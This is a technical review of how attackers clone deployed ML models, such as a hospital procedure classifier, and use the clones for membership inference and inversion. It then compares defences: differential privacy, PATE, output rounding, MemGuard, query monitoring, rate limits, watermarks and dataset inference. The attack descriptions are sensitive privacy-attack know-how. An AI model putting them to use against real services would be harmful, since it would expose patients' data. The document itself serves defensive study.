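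In its audit guidance *Information security and integrity*, the ICO lists model theft among the risks to assess and, under a separate heading, expects measures against inversion and membership inference. The guidance doesn't describe a privacy attack on a stolen copy, so a provider could complete both parts without learning what a clone would reveal about the original model's training data.

Since 12 May 2026, the ICO has had a legal duty to write a more binding document, a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. Arnold & Porter expects it to take effect in 2027 (*The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). Privacy Laws & Business was still previewing its likely contents in *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

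The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in January 2024 and revised it in 2025. The taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary, not a legal test. NIST classes model extraction, membership inference and data reconstruction as privacy attacks, and notes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. The taxonomy is therefore the most relevant of these documents to the threat from clones, but it sets no pass mark for a provider's test.

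### Whether it has happened

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an attacker cloning a live service and using the clone to identify people in the service's training data or reconstruct information about them. The ICO illustrates inversion with two research demonstrations, neither of which used a clone. One inferred genetic markers from a model that predicted drug doses. The other reconstructed faces, which human reviewers matched to the right people with 95% accuracy.

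Researchers have carried out both halves of the attack separately. Liang and colleagues cloned commercial services whose training data they couldn't see. Xiao and colleagues ran membership inference on a clone made through Huawei's platform, but they had trained the original themselves, so they knew which records it was trained on and could check their guesses. Researchers attacking somebody else's service couldn't check theirs without the provider's help, which may be one reason why no study reports the complete attack on such a service.

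A criminal or a curious insurer would have no reason to publish the attack, and the patients would be unlikely to find out, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the attack is rare. It is somewhat better evidence that the attack isn't yet a common source of visible harm, since widespread blackmail or discrimination based on such lists would probably have led to complaints.

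## Defences applied when the original is trained

A provider who finds a leak before launch can still change how they train the original. If the trained model retains little of any one patient's record, its answers can't pass much of that record to a clone. Several training methods reduce what a model retains, but of those described below, only differential privacy has a proof that also covers future clones.

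### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one on a data set $D$ that includes a patient's record and one on a data set $D'$ that leaves it out. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

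and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. With a small $\varepsilon$, one record hardly changes the odds of any outcome. The $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails, and providers usually keep it below one divided by the number of records.

The standard way to train a network like this is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) describe in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. It changes ordinary training in two places (steps 3 and 4):

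1. Pick a random sample of records, about $L$ of them.
2. Compute each record's gradient $g_i$, the change in the weights that this record alone would call for.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every coordinate, and divide by $L$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

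5. Update the weights with $\tilde g$ and repeat.

Suppose $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 4$. A patient with an unusual record might have a gradient of length 10, which clipping reduces to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 4 in every coordinate, so it easily hides that patient's contribution. If the gradients of 100 patients all point the same way, their clipped sum has length 100 and stands out clearly from the noise. The model can therefore learn what many patients have in common.

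Each training step leaks a little information about the records, and a separate calculation adds up the total. With 10,000 records, samples of about 100, $\sigma = 4$ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, while an older method gives 9.34 for the same training run. A provider who quotes an $\varepsilon$ should therefore also state how they calculated it.

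The differential privacy guarantee covers a single record, but a patient may have several. If a patient has five hospital stays in the file, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per record weakens to $\varepsilon = 5$ for the five together, with a larger $\delta$. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's stays as one record and clipping their combined gradient.

### Why every clone inherits the guarantee

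To build a clone, an attacker queries the original and trains a new model on the answers. Call this whole process $g$, and suppose first that it involves no random choices. For any set $S$ of clones, some set of originals leads to a clone in $S$. The clone lands in $S$ exactly when the original lands in that other set, and differential privacy already limits how much a patient's record can change the probability of that. So

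$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[g(M(D')) \in S] + \delta,$$

with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the attacker does make random choices, the inequality holds for each possible set of choices and therefore also on average. This is the data-processing inequality again, and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove a version of it for differential privacy in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*.

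The guarantee holds for any number of queries, because even the complete set of weights would reveal no more than the guarantee allows. It also holds for any attack the clone's owner uses, including attacks no one has invented yet.

The differential privacy guarantee covers only the steps that the provider made private, so if the hospital rescales its inputs using averages over its patients, those averages need noise too. It also covers only the data in the private training run. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, warns that private fine-tuning does not protect the data used in a model's earlier, ordinary training. A clone could still reveal that data.

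### The limit on membership inference

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, restate the guarantee as a limit on any membership test:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can find at most about 2.7% of members. The table gives the limit for other values, ignoring $\delta$.

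| $\varepsilon$ | At a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | none | 15% | 1.5% |
| 8 | none | none | 30% |
| 20 | none | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%. At $\varepsilon = 20$ and a false positive rate of 1%, it gives about 485 million per cent. The guarantee still holds mathematically, but it doesn't rule out an attack that is almost always right.

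The formula also limits how much an attacker can trust a positive result. Ignoring $\delta$ again, the result can multiply the odds of membership by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a neighbour is in the data could become at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 95% sure at $\varepsilon = 3$. For the patient with five stays and $\varepsilon = 1$ per record, the limit is above 99%.

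### Measured protection

A model can leak much less than its $\varepsilon$ allows, since the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible data set and attacker. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on shopping histories at $\varepsilon = 10$. A simple loss attack identified 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, hardly better than guessing. Rearranging the formula gives a lower limit of $\ln(7.8/5) \approx 0.44$, so the smallest $\varepsilon$ that holds for this training procedure is between 0.44 and 10, ignoring sampling error. A stronger attack or a better proof would narrow this range.

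LoMime is the most direct test of these defences on a clone. Oksuz and colleagues retrained their Location model with DP-SGD and with two ordinary measures against overfitting, dropout and L2 regularisation. They cloned each version and ran the boundary-distance attack on originals and clones. Dropout switches off a random share $p$ of the network's units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of them. L2 regularisation adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the large weights that a network often needs to fit individual records.

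| Defence | Test accuracy of original | AUC on original | AUC on clone | Fidelity of clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 0.892 | 0.896 | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 20$ | 60.0% | 0.764 | 0.735 | 85.4% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 50$ | 60.1% | 0.838 | 0.818 | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 200$ | 60.9% | 0.833 | 0.831 | 85.0% |
| Dropout, $p = 0.2$ | 61.9% | 0.855 | 0.844 | 90.8% |
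| Dropout, $p = 0.8$ | 61.3% | 0.850 | 0.842 | 92.7% |
| L2, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | 62.9% | 0.858 | 0.855 | 91.6% |
| L2, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 66.6% | 0.831 | 0.830 | 91.6% |

DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 20$ reduced the leak most. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, although Oksuz and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as notable. Agreement with the undefended original fell sharply, to 66%, but that isn't in itself a loss of usefulness, because two models that are each right 60% of the time can easily disagree on a third of the inputs.

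The paper also concludes that defences other than strong differential privacy have limited effect, but it didn't test strong differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 20$ the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the drop from 0.892 to 0.764 is evidence only about one attack on one small model. An attack that allows for how hard each record is to predict, such as LiRA, might find more leakage.

Small differences in the table mean little. Every attack accuracy in these defence tests is a multiple of 1/300, which suggests that the tests used 300 records. The margin of error would then be four or five percentage points either way. The drop in attack accuracy on the original at $\varepsilon = 20$, from 88.7% to 73.7%, is well outside that margin, but the differences between dropout settings are not.

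L2 regularisation looks like the easiest defence for a provider to choose. The strongest setting reduced the AUC by about 0.06 on both models and raised the original's accuracy by almost six points. In Jebreel and colleagues' LiRA tests on photographs, measures against overfitting also reduced the leak and improved accuracy. However, an AUC of 0.83 is still a serious leak, and neither dropout nor L2 sets a limit on what a better attack could find.

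### What private training costs

Differential privacy appears to reduce performance very little in the Location results because $\varepsilon = 20$ is such a weak privacy requirement. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the loss at stricter settings on two medical collections, EyePACS (photographs of retinas) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). The figures below are AUCs for the diagnosis, as percentages, so higher is better. All come from the same network design, trained either from scratch or from a version pretrained on ImageNet.

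| Data | Starting point | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS | ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| CheXpert | Scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert | ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

On the retinal images, the pretrained network lost about four points when privacy was set at $\varepsilon = 3$, and another ten at $\varepsilon = 1$. Better models exist. For CheXpert, Mokhtari and colleagues list earlier results of 86.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 89.2 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 93.7 without privacy, a loss of 4.5 to 7.4 points.

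CheXpert has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. The study's privacy definition protects single images, so a patient with several X-rays gets a weaker guarantee than the one stated in the column headings.

Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to results on medical images. The pretrained network reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but it was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many similar pictures. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD's best accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ without pretraining is 56.4%. The paper's own method reaches 82.96%, but it protects only the images, not the labels. That would be a poor trade-off for the hospital, because its labels are the procedures its patients had.

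Language models lose more accuracy when trained with differential privacy. Google trained *VaultGemma*, which has a billion parameters, at $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model answered 11% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. Google found no memorised text when it prompted *VaultGemma* with the openings of about a million training passages, but all the ordinary Gemma models had memorised some.

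Fine-tuning an existing model privately takes less compute, but it can still reduce accuracy substantially. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small LLaMA model sorted 90% of news articles correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% after private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 80% to 48%, compared with 33% for guessing.

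For a hospital that drafts discharge letters, false statements may matter more than average accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, the real article supported 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after differentially private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so private training brought no measurable improvement. On science topics, private training lowered the figure less, from 56.1% to 53.5%. Privately trained models often scored better on the usual measure of how well a model predicts text while getting more facts wrong, so that measure didn't reveal the problem.

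### PATE, duplicates and plain distillation

A provider can also get differential privacy by distilling its own models under strict conditions. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced this method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. The provider splits the private records into separate groups and trains one teacher on each. The teachers then vote on labels for public, unlabelled records. If $n_j(x)$ teachers choose class $j$ for record $x$, the label is

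$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \text{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) \right\},$$

where Lap is random noise with a typical size of $1/\gamma$ votes. The provider trains a student on these labels, offers only the student to customers and keeps the teachers private. In the terms used here, the student is the original that an attacker might clone.

Each patient's record goes to one teacher, so it can change only one vote. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the noise is around 20 votes and each label adds at most 0.1 to $\varepsilon$. For 100 labels, simple addition would give $\varepsilon = 10$, and a standard theorem reduces that to 5.8. Papernot and colleagues reduced it to 2.04 by accounting for how strongly the teachers agreed, since one changed vote rarely affects the label when nearly all the others are the same. The student classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. On photographs of house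 numbers, 1,000 labels gave $\varepsilon = 8.19$ and an accuracy of 90.66%.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) improves the method by withholding a label when the teachers disagree, because such labels use the most privacy budget and are also the most likely to be wrong. With this change and a different kind of noise, the paper reports good accuracy at $\varepsilon$ below 1 on a task with 150 classes. It also adds noise to the published $\varepsilon$, because that figure is calculated from the teachers' agreement and so depends on the private data.

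PATE needs enough records to split among its teacher models. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) cites a comparison in which PATE often gave a better privacy-utility trade-off than DP-SGD where the data could be divided effectively. The hospital has 10,000 training records covering 100 procedures, so each of 100 teachers would see about one example per procedure. DP-SGD would probably suit the hospital's model better.

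Ordinary distillation lacks the separate groups, the noise and the fixed number of labels that make PATE private. A provider who releases a plain student in place of the original may protect the typical patient, but Jagielski and colleagues found that the most exposed records gained little. They recommend removing from the student's data any record that nearly duplicates one of the teacher's. A provider can do that for its own student but does not control which records an attacker sends.

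Duplicates in the training set weaken differential privacy, but the provider can control them. Google's mixture for *VaultGemma* could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. In the worst case, $\varepsilon = 2$ per sequence becomes 14 for a passage that appears seven times. Removing exact copies is easy, but it doesn't merge five different records of one patient.

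### Training against inversion

Differentially private training does not always prevent the kind of model inversion that recovers the look of a class, since GAMIN achieved this on a differentially private model. Mokhtari and colleagues' claim that private training provably prevents model inversion as well as membership inference is therefore too strong for this kind of inversion. The face model that LOKT attacked was trained on about 30 photographs of each person, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per photograph would become about $\varepsilon = 30$ for the person, which is no protection for their likeness.

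BiDO and MID approach the problem differently. Both follow a principle that Zhou and colleagues describe in their survey, which is to penalise a model during training when what it computes depends too closely on its inputs. MID applies the penalty to the model's output. In addition to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$, it minimises the mutual information between the input $X$ and the prediction $\hat Y$:

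$$\min \; \mathcal{L}(\hat Y, Y) + \lambda\, I(X; \hat Y).$$

Suppose a face model gives one photograph of a person a probability of 0.99 and another 0.90. The difference carries information about lighting, angle or expression, which an inversion attack can use to construct a realistic face. MID pushes the model to give both photographs nearly the same output. Too large a $\lambda$ also removes the information needed to distinguish people, which lowers accuracy.

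BiDO, short for bilateral dependency optimisation, works on the internal features $Z_j$ at each layer $j$:

$$\min \; \mathcal{L}(\hat Y, Y) + \lambda_x \sum_j d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j d(Z_j, Y).$$

Here $d$ measures statistical dependence. The first sum discourages features that preserve details of the photograph, and the second rewards features that identify the person, which helps limit the loss of accuracy.

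Both penalties are averages over the training data and do not measure what the weights retain about a particular record, so a model can score well while one unusual patient remains exposed. Neither has a theorem like the one that extends differential privacy's guarantee to a clone. LOKT, which attacks through clones, still succeeded for about 60% of people against models trained with each penalty. If each class in a model is one person, a provider who wants a guarantee would have to apply differential privacy to all of a person's photographs together. That would be difficult, because the model's purpose is to learn what each person looks like.

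## Defences at the interface and after a clone exists

A provider who can't retrain the original can still decide what the interface returns and how many queries it answers. These measures apply while the attacker is building the clone. Once the clone is finished, the provider can't interfere with attacks on it and can only try to prove that someone copied the model.

### Returning less

The simplest measures are to round the probabilities, return only the top class with its score, or return only the label. They take little computation, but customers lose information. A doctor, for example, would want to know whether the model gives a predicted procedure a probability of 0.99 or 0.51.

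Rounding a model's output probabilities does almost nothing against membership inference. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) reports attacks on models trained on three data sets, including the Texas hospital stays. On the hospital model, one attack classified 68.9% of records correctly from exact probabilities and 69.2% after rounding them to one decimal place. On the other two data sets, rounding changed the result by 0.1 percentage points. The attacker did the rounding in these tests, but would receive the same numbers from a service that rounded its answers.

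Returning less output doesn't prevent cloning. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) found in *Prediction Poisoning* that it was ineffective against the cloning of deep networks. When Xiao and colleagues' attack received only the top class and its score, its clone lost about three points of fidelity. Hiding scores is more effective for simple models, which took Tramèr and colleagues up to 100 times as many queries to clone with labels alone.

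Removing scores from the interface does not stop a clone from producing its own. Even if the hospital's interface returns only "hip replacement", a network trained on many such labels calculates a probability for every procedure on any record.

Hiding scores can still reduce how much information about the patients reaches the clone. In Jagielski and colleagues' distillation tests, sharpening the teacher's probabilities almost into plain labels cut the number of members found to about a quarter. But the reduction varies. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) measured how differently clones responded to the original model's training images and to other images. The difference in a clone trained on labels was 96% as large as in one trained on full probabilities for CIFAR-10, and 58% as large for CIFAR-100.

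### Altering the probabilities

MemGuard keeps the probabilities but changes them to hide membership. The provider trains its own membership classifier, which looks at a list of probabilities and estimates how likely it is that the record was a member. For each query, MemGuard looks for a small change to the probabilities that moves this estimate to about 0.5 without changing the top class. It then makes the change with probability

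$$p = \min\left(\frac{B}{d},\, 1\right),$$

where $d$ is the size of the change, added up over all classes, and $B$ is the average distortion the provider will accept. If the change has size 0.4 and the budget is 0.2, MemGuard alters the answer half the time. It gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a query, so asking again reveals nothing more. If the change wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.5, MemGuard leaves the answer alone.

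On the Location data, an average distortion of about 0.8 reduced every tested attack to guessing. On a set of tissue images, 0.3 was enough for one attack and 0.7 for the rest. These are large changes, since with two classes, lowering the top probability from 0.99 to 0.60 is a distortion of 0.78.

MemGuard leaves the predicted labels unchanged, and these also leak information about membership. The hospital model in these tests correctly classified 99.98% of its training records and 51.59% of new ones. The gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the predicted label is correct, would therefore be right about 74% of the time, with or without MemGuard. No attack in the paper exceeded 74.0% on the undefended model.

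Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard to defend against attacks that query the original model about a record, but an attacker with a clone can query the clone instead. MemGuard might weaken a clone trained on the altered probabilities, but it can't affect one trained only on labels.

Prediction poisoning alters the probabilities a model returns so that they mislead the clone's training. Orekondy and colleagues report that it withstood strong cloning attacks that used tens of thousands of queries and raised the attacker's error by up to 85 times, with minimal impact on honest users. How much this harms the clone depends on its original error, since an 85-fold increase turns 1% into 85% but 0.1% into 8.5%.

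A defence that alters the model's outputs but preserves the top label has no effect on a clone trained only on labels, while one that changes the top label gives honest customers wrong predictions. Jagielski and colleagues' distillation tests also showed that a less accurate clone isn't necessarily more private.

### Noise near the decision boundary

One compromise is to change labels only where they reveal most about the original's decision boundary. Zheng, Ye and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as a "boundary differentially private layer", BDPL, which *FDINet* (2023), a later defence against cloning, cites. The layer sits between the model and the customer. If an input lies within a set distance of the boundary, the layer randomises the label. For a two-class model, it returns the true label with probability

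$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}}$$

and the other label otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $q$ is about 0.84, so roughly one borderline input in six gets the wrong answer. The noise limits how precisely an attacker can locate the boundary, however many queries they send.

Despite its name, the layer does not make the patients' records differentially private. Its $\varepsilon$ limits what the answers reveal about whether two inputs near the boundary have the same true label, but not what they reveal about who was in the training set. Members tend to lie far from the boundary, where the layer adds no noise. The noise makes predictions less reliable for customers with borderline cases, who may need a reliable prediction most.

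### Watching and limiting queries

*PRADA* (2018) detects cloning by measuring how far each of a customer's new queries lies from their earlier ones. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker's synthetic queries often produce a different shape. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from the expected curve.

Detecting cloning from query patterns works best when the queries look unlike normal use. Maini and colleagues point out that cloning queries can resemble legitimate ones. Some clones also need very few queries, which leaves little evidence of a pattern. Tramèr and colleagues cloned logistic regressions with an average of 41 queries. False alarms must also be rare. If a service has 10,000 customers, one of whom is cloning the model, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 innocent ones. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting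 Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, conclude that existing defences can detect or slow cloning but can't prevent it.

A rate limit slows cloning even if the provider cannot detect it. At 1,000 queries a day, LoMime's million-query clone of the hospital model would take 2.7 years. Marich's clone of a news classifier, which used 1,070 queries, would take just over a day. A provider should therefore set the limit using the fidelity curve of its own test clone, then check how many honest customers would reach it. For the limit to work, the provider must also know which accounts belong to the same customer.

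Higher prices have a similar effect but are harder to target. At the commercial price Choquette-Choo and colleagues quoted, a million queries cost $100. A tenfold increase would raise that only to $1,000, which a company could still afford, and would multiply every honest customer's bill by ten.

Proof of work requires a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. A 2022 method by Dziedzic and colleagues, which Szyller and Asokan list among those that slow cloning, sets harder puzzles for queries that reveal more. If each puzzle took one second, a clinic sending 50 queries a day would spend 50 seconds on them, while a million queries would take one computer 11.6 days. An attacker with more computers can finish sooner, so the puzzles increase the computing work required but don't limit what anyone can learn.

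### Protecting explanations

A service that returns explanations has another output to protect. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers, using a membership attack that sees only the explanation. To reduce the leak, they tuned adjustable methods, such as LIME and SHAP, searching for settings that leaked little while keeping the explanations stable. For methods without such settings, they clipped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise.

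On CIFAR-10, adjusting the settings cut the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate from 10.26% to 0.12% for LIME, and from 5.04% to zero for SHAP. The paper summarises the reductions as 46.5% to 95%, while usefulness fell by no more than 3.3% on average. Some methods still leaked heavily after the changes, including Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule and exposed 20% of members on CIFAR-100, down from 43%.

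Usefulness here means that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. A blank explanation would fit that definition perfectly, so the small loss in usefulness doesn't establish that the explanations still help anyone.

The attack may also detect something other than membership. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on members and non-members from the same source, it found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. It became strong after they trained it with non-members from a different source. Training the CIFAR-100 model with DP-SGD also raised the leak measured through Anchors from 43% to 62%, which would be surprising if the attack measured only membership.

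Safer explanations give little protection once a clone exists, because the attacker can generate unprotected explanations from the clone. Oksuz and colleagues note in their review that attacks using the clone's explanations can continue after the provider stops offering its own. They also describe a cloning attack in which adding simple noise to the explanations changed the clone's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. DeepLeak is most useful against someone who attacks the original model through its explanations.

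### Watermarks

A watermark helps a provider prove that a suspect model is a copy. In one common design, the provider adds some out-of-place examples to the training data and gives them preset labels. For example, a hospital could add records that no real patient would have. If a competitor's model returns the preset labels for many of these records, it was probably copied from the hospital's model.

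The strength of the evidence depends on how often an unrelated model would match by luck. With $m$ classes and $n$ planted examples, the probability of at least $k$ matches is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-j},$$

assuming that an unrelated model hits each preset label with probability $1/m$. With ten classes and 100 examples, 12 matches would happen by luck about 30% of the time, and 36 matches about three times in a trillion.

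The examples planted in a model as a watermark lie far from the normal data, so a clone trained on ordinary queries may never learn them. A provider can instead add the watermark at the interface by returning preset wrong answers to a few queries. A clone trained on those answers tends to learn them, but honest customers occasionally receive wrong answers too.

Testing for a watermark doesn't require the provider to reveal any patient's record, but the result shows only where the model came from. A court order to delete the clone ends its use only if the copier complies and nobody else has a copy.

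### Dataset inference

Dataset inference uses the original model's training data as the identifying mark, so it works on models that the provider has already released. A clone that copies the original's decision boundary also copies some of the extra distance between that boundary and the training records. The method works because these traces of the training data survive in the clone.

To test a suspect model through its interface, the provider starts from a private record, steps in a random direction until the model's label changes, and records the distance. It does this 30 times. A small network, trained on known members and non-members of the original model's training set, turns the 30 distances into one score. The provider repeats this for several private and public records, then runs a statistical test on the difference between the average private and public scores.

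Averaging lets the test succeed where inference about one record fails. Maini and colleagues analyse a two-class linear model with $m$ training records and $D$ features that are pure noise. The probability of being right is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{2m}}\right) \text{ for one record, and } \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{D}{8}}\right) \text{ for the whole data set.}$$

With 50,000 records and 900 noise features, the first is about 54% and the second is practically 100%.

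They then tested real networks using ten private records at a time. In the table, the effect is the difference between the average scores, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the suspect model had no connection to the private data.

| Model tested | CIFAR-10 effect | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 effect | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1.823 | $10^{-42}$ | 1.967 | $10^{-44}$ |
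| Clone trained on probabilities | 1.048 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.184 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Clone trained on labels | 1.006 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.107 | $10^{-1}$ |
| Independent model | −0.397 | 0.675 | −1.793 | 1 |

Both clones kept more than half of the original's effect on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 ten records weren't enough for a convincing accusation. The cloning queries probably helped on CIFAR-10, because they were the 500,000 images most similar to CIFAR-10 in the larger collection it was drawn from.

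A positive result is evidence that the clone carries information about the training set as a group. It doesn't mean anyone can pick out a particular patient. But an outsider with records from one clinic might use the same kind of test to learn that the hospital had trained on that clinic's patients.

The test itself poses a serious privacy risk. Testing 100 records means sending the suspected copier up to 30,000 queries, all built around private records. A hospital could hardly share its patients' data this way. A neutral arbitrator with access to both models could run the test instead.

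Dataset inference can also flag a model as stolen when its owner trained it on separate data from the same population, as Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*. In one simplified case, a provider that reveals 10,000 of its 50,000 private records would still wrongly accuse such a model 31% of the time. They also found false accusations in experiments with real networks. Two hospitals with similar patients could easily face this problem. The test can also miss a stolen model, although in their experiments the thief lost between 6 and 13 points of accuracy.

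Researchers have since extended dataset inference to language models. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) addresses the case where a provider has no comparable records outside the training set.

### Defences that interfere with one another

A provider that trains with DP-SGD may lose its watermark, because DP-SGD limits the influence of unusual examples, including those planted as the watermark. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models to study such conflicts between defences. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 3$, the share of planted examples that the original model labelled as intended fell from 97% to 36% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 99% to 30% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and from 97% to 12% on CIFAR-10.

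They count any drop of more than 30 points as a conflict. By the formula for chance matches, 30 or 36 matches out of 100 would still be strong evidence, but 12 would be worthless. These figures are for the original model, and a clone would have to inherit its already weak mark.

Training on the planted examples without DP-SGD's noise restored the watermark on the two easier data sets and raised watermark accuracy to 67% on CIFAR-10. Although the planted examples aren't patient records, training on them changes the same weights, and Szyller and Asokan question whether the resulting model still has its privacy guarantee.

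Dataset inference still worked on the models trained with DP-SGD. One explanation is that DP-SGD's privacy guarantee protects single records and is weaker for groups, while dataset inference combines evidence from many records. Another is that the test responded to the type of data, as it does when it wrongly flags an independent model as stolen. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that traces of individual records survived DP-SGD.

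Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a rule for predicting conflicts between defences without testing every combination. If two defences act at the same stage, the rule predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or data set, because it may overwrite the earlier one. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, it predicts that DP-SGD will conflict with a watermark, because the watermark relies on the model memorising odd examples and DP-SGD suppresses that memorisation.

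The rule's balanced accuracy, which gives conflicts and compatible pairs equal weight, was 90% on eight combinations from earlier work and 86% on 30 new ones. Assuming that defences at different stages are compatible scored 40% and 36%. The rule doesn't account for how much accuracy the model loses, and Duddu and colleagues didn't test query monitoring or MemGuard. A hospital can still combine DP-SGD with label-only answers and a rate limit, because later processing can't weaken the differential privacy guarantee.

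Adversarial training, which defends a model against small input changes designed to cause mistakes, can also make the model easier to clone. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found that it often raised the fidelity of clones, in one case from 88% to nearly 100% on a set of faces, though the original model also became less accurate on that set. They suggest that adversarial training makes decision boundaries more predictable. They did not measure what the clones revealed about the original's training data.

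### The defences compared

| Defence | Stage | Evidence | Cost to honest users | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, top score or label only | Making the clone | Rounding barely affects membership attacks; labels alone raise the query cost for simple models | Less information about confidence | The clone's own scores and gradients |
| MemGuard | Attacks on the original; perhaps making the clone | Reduces tested score-based attacks to guessing | Distorted probabilities | Labels, and clones trained on them |
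| Prediction poisoning | Making the clone | Raises the attacker's error by up to 85 times | Distorted probabilities | Clones trained on labels, if the top label stays the same |
| Boundary noise | Making the clone | Limits how precisely queries can locate the boundary | Wrong answers in borderline cases | Membership signals away from the boundary |
| PRADA | Making the clone | Detects unusual query patterns | False alarms | Cloning that resembles normal use |
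| Rate limits, pricing, proof of work | Making the clone | Effect grows with the number of queries needed | Delays, higher bills or computing time | Clones that need few queries |
| DeepLeak | Attacks on the original through explanations | Cuts the measured leak by 46.5% to 95%, but the attack may not measure only membership | Possibly less helpful explanations | Explanations computed from the clone |
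| Watermark | Proving the theft | Strong when the clone learns the mark; DP-SGD can weaken or erase it | A few wrong answers, if planted at the interface | Everything the clone already reveals |
| Dataset inference | Proving the theft | Detects clones on CIFAR-10, less clearly on CIFAR-100; can accuse innocent models | None for customers, but the test may disclose patients' records | Everything the clone already reveals |
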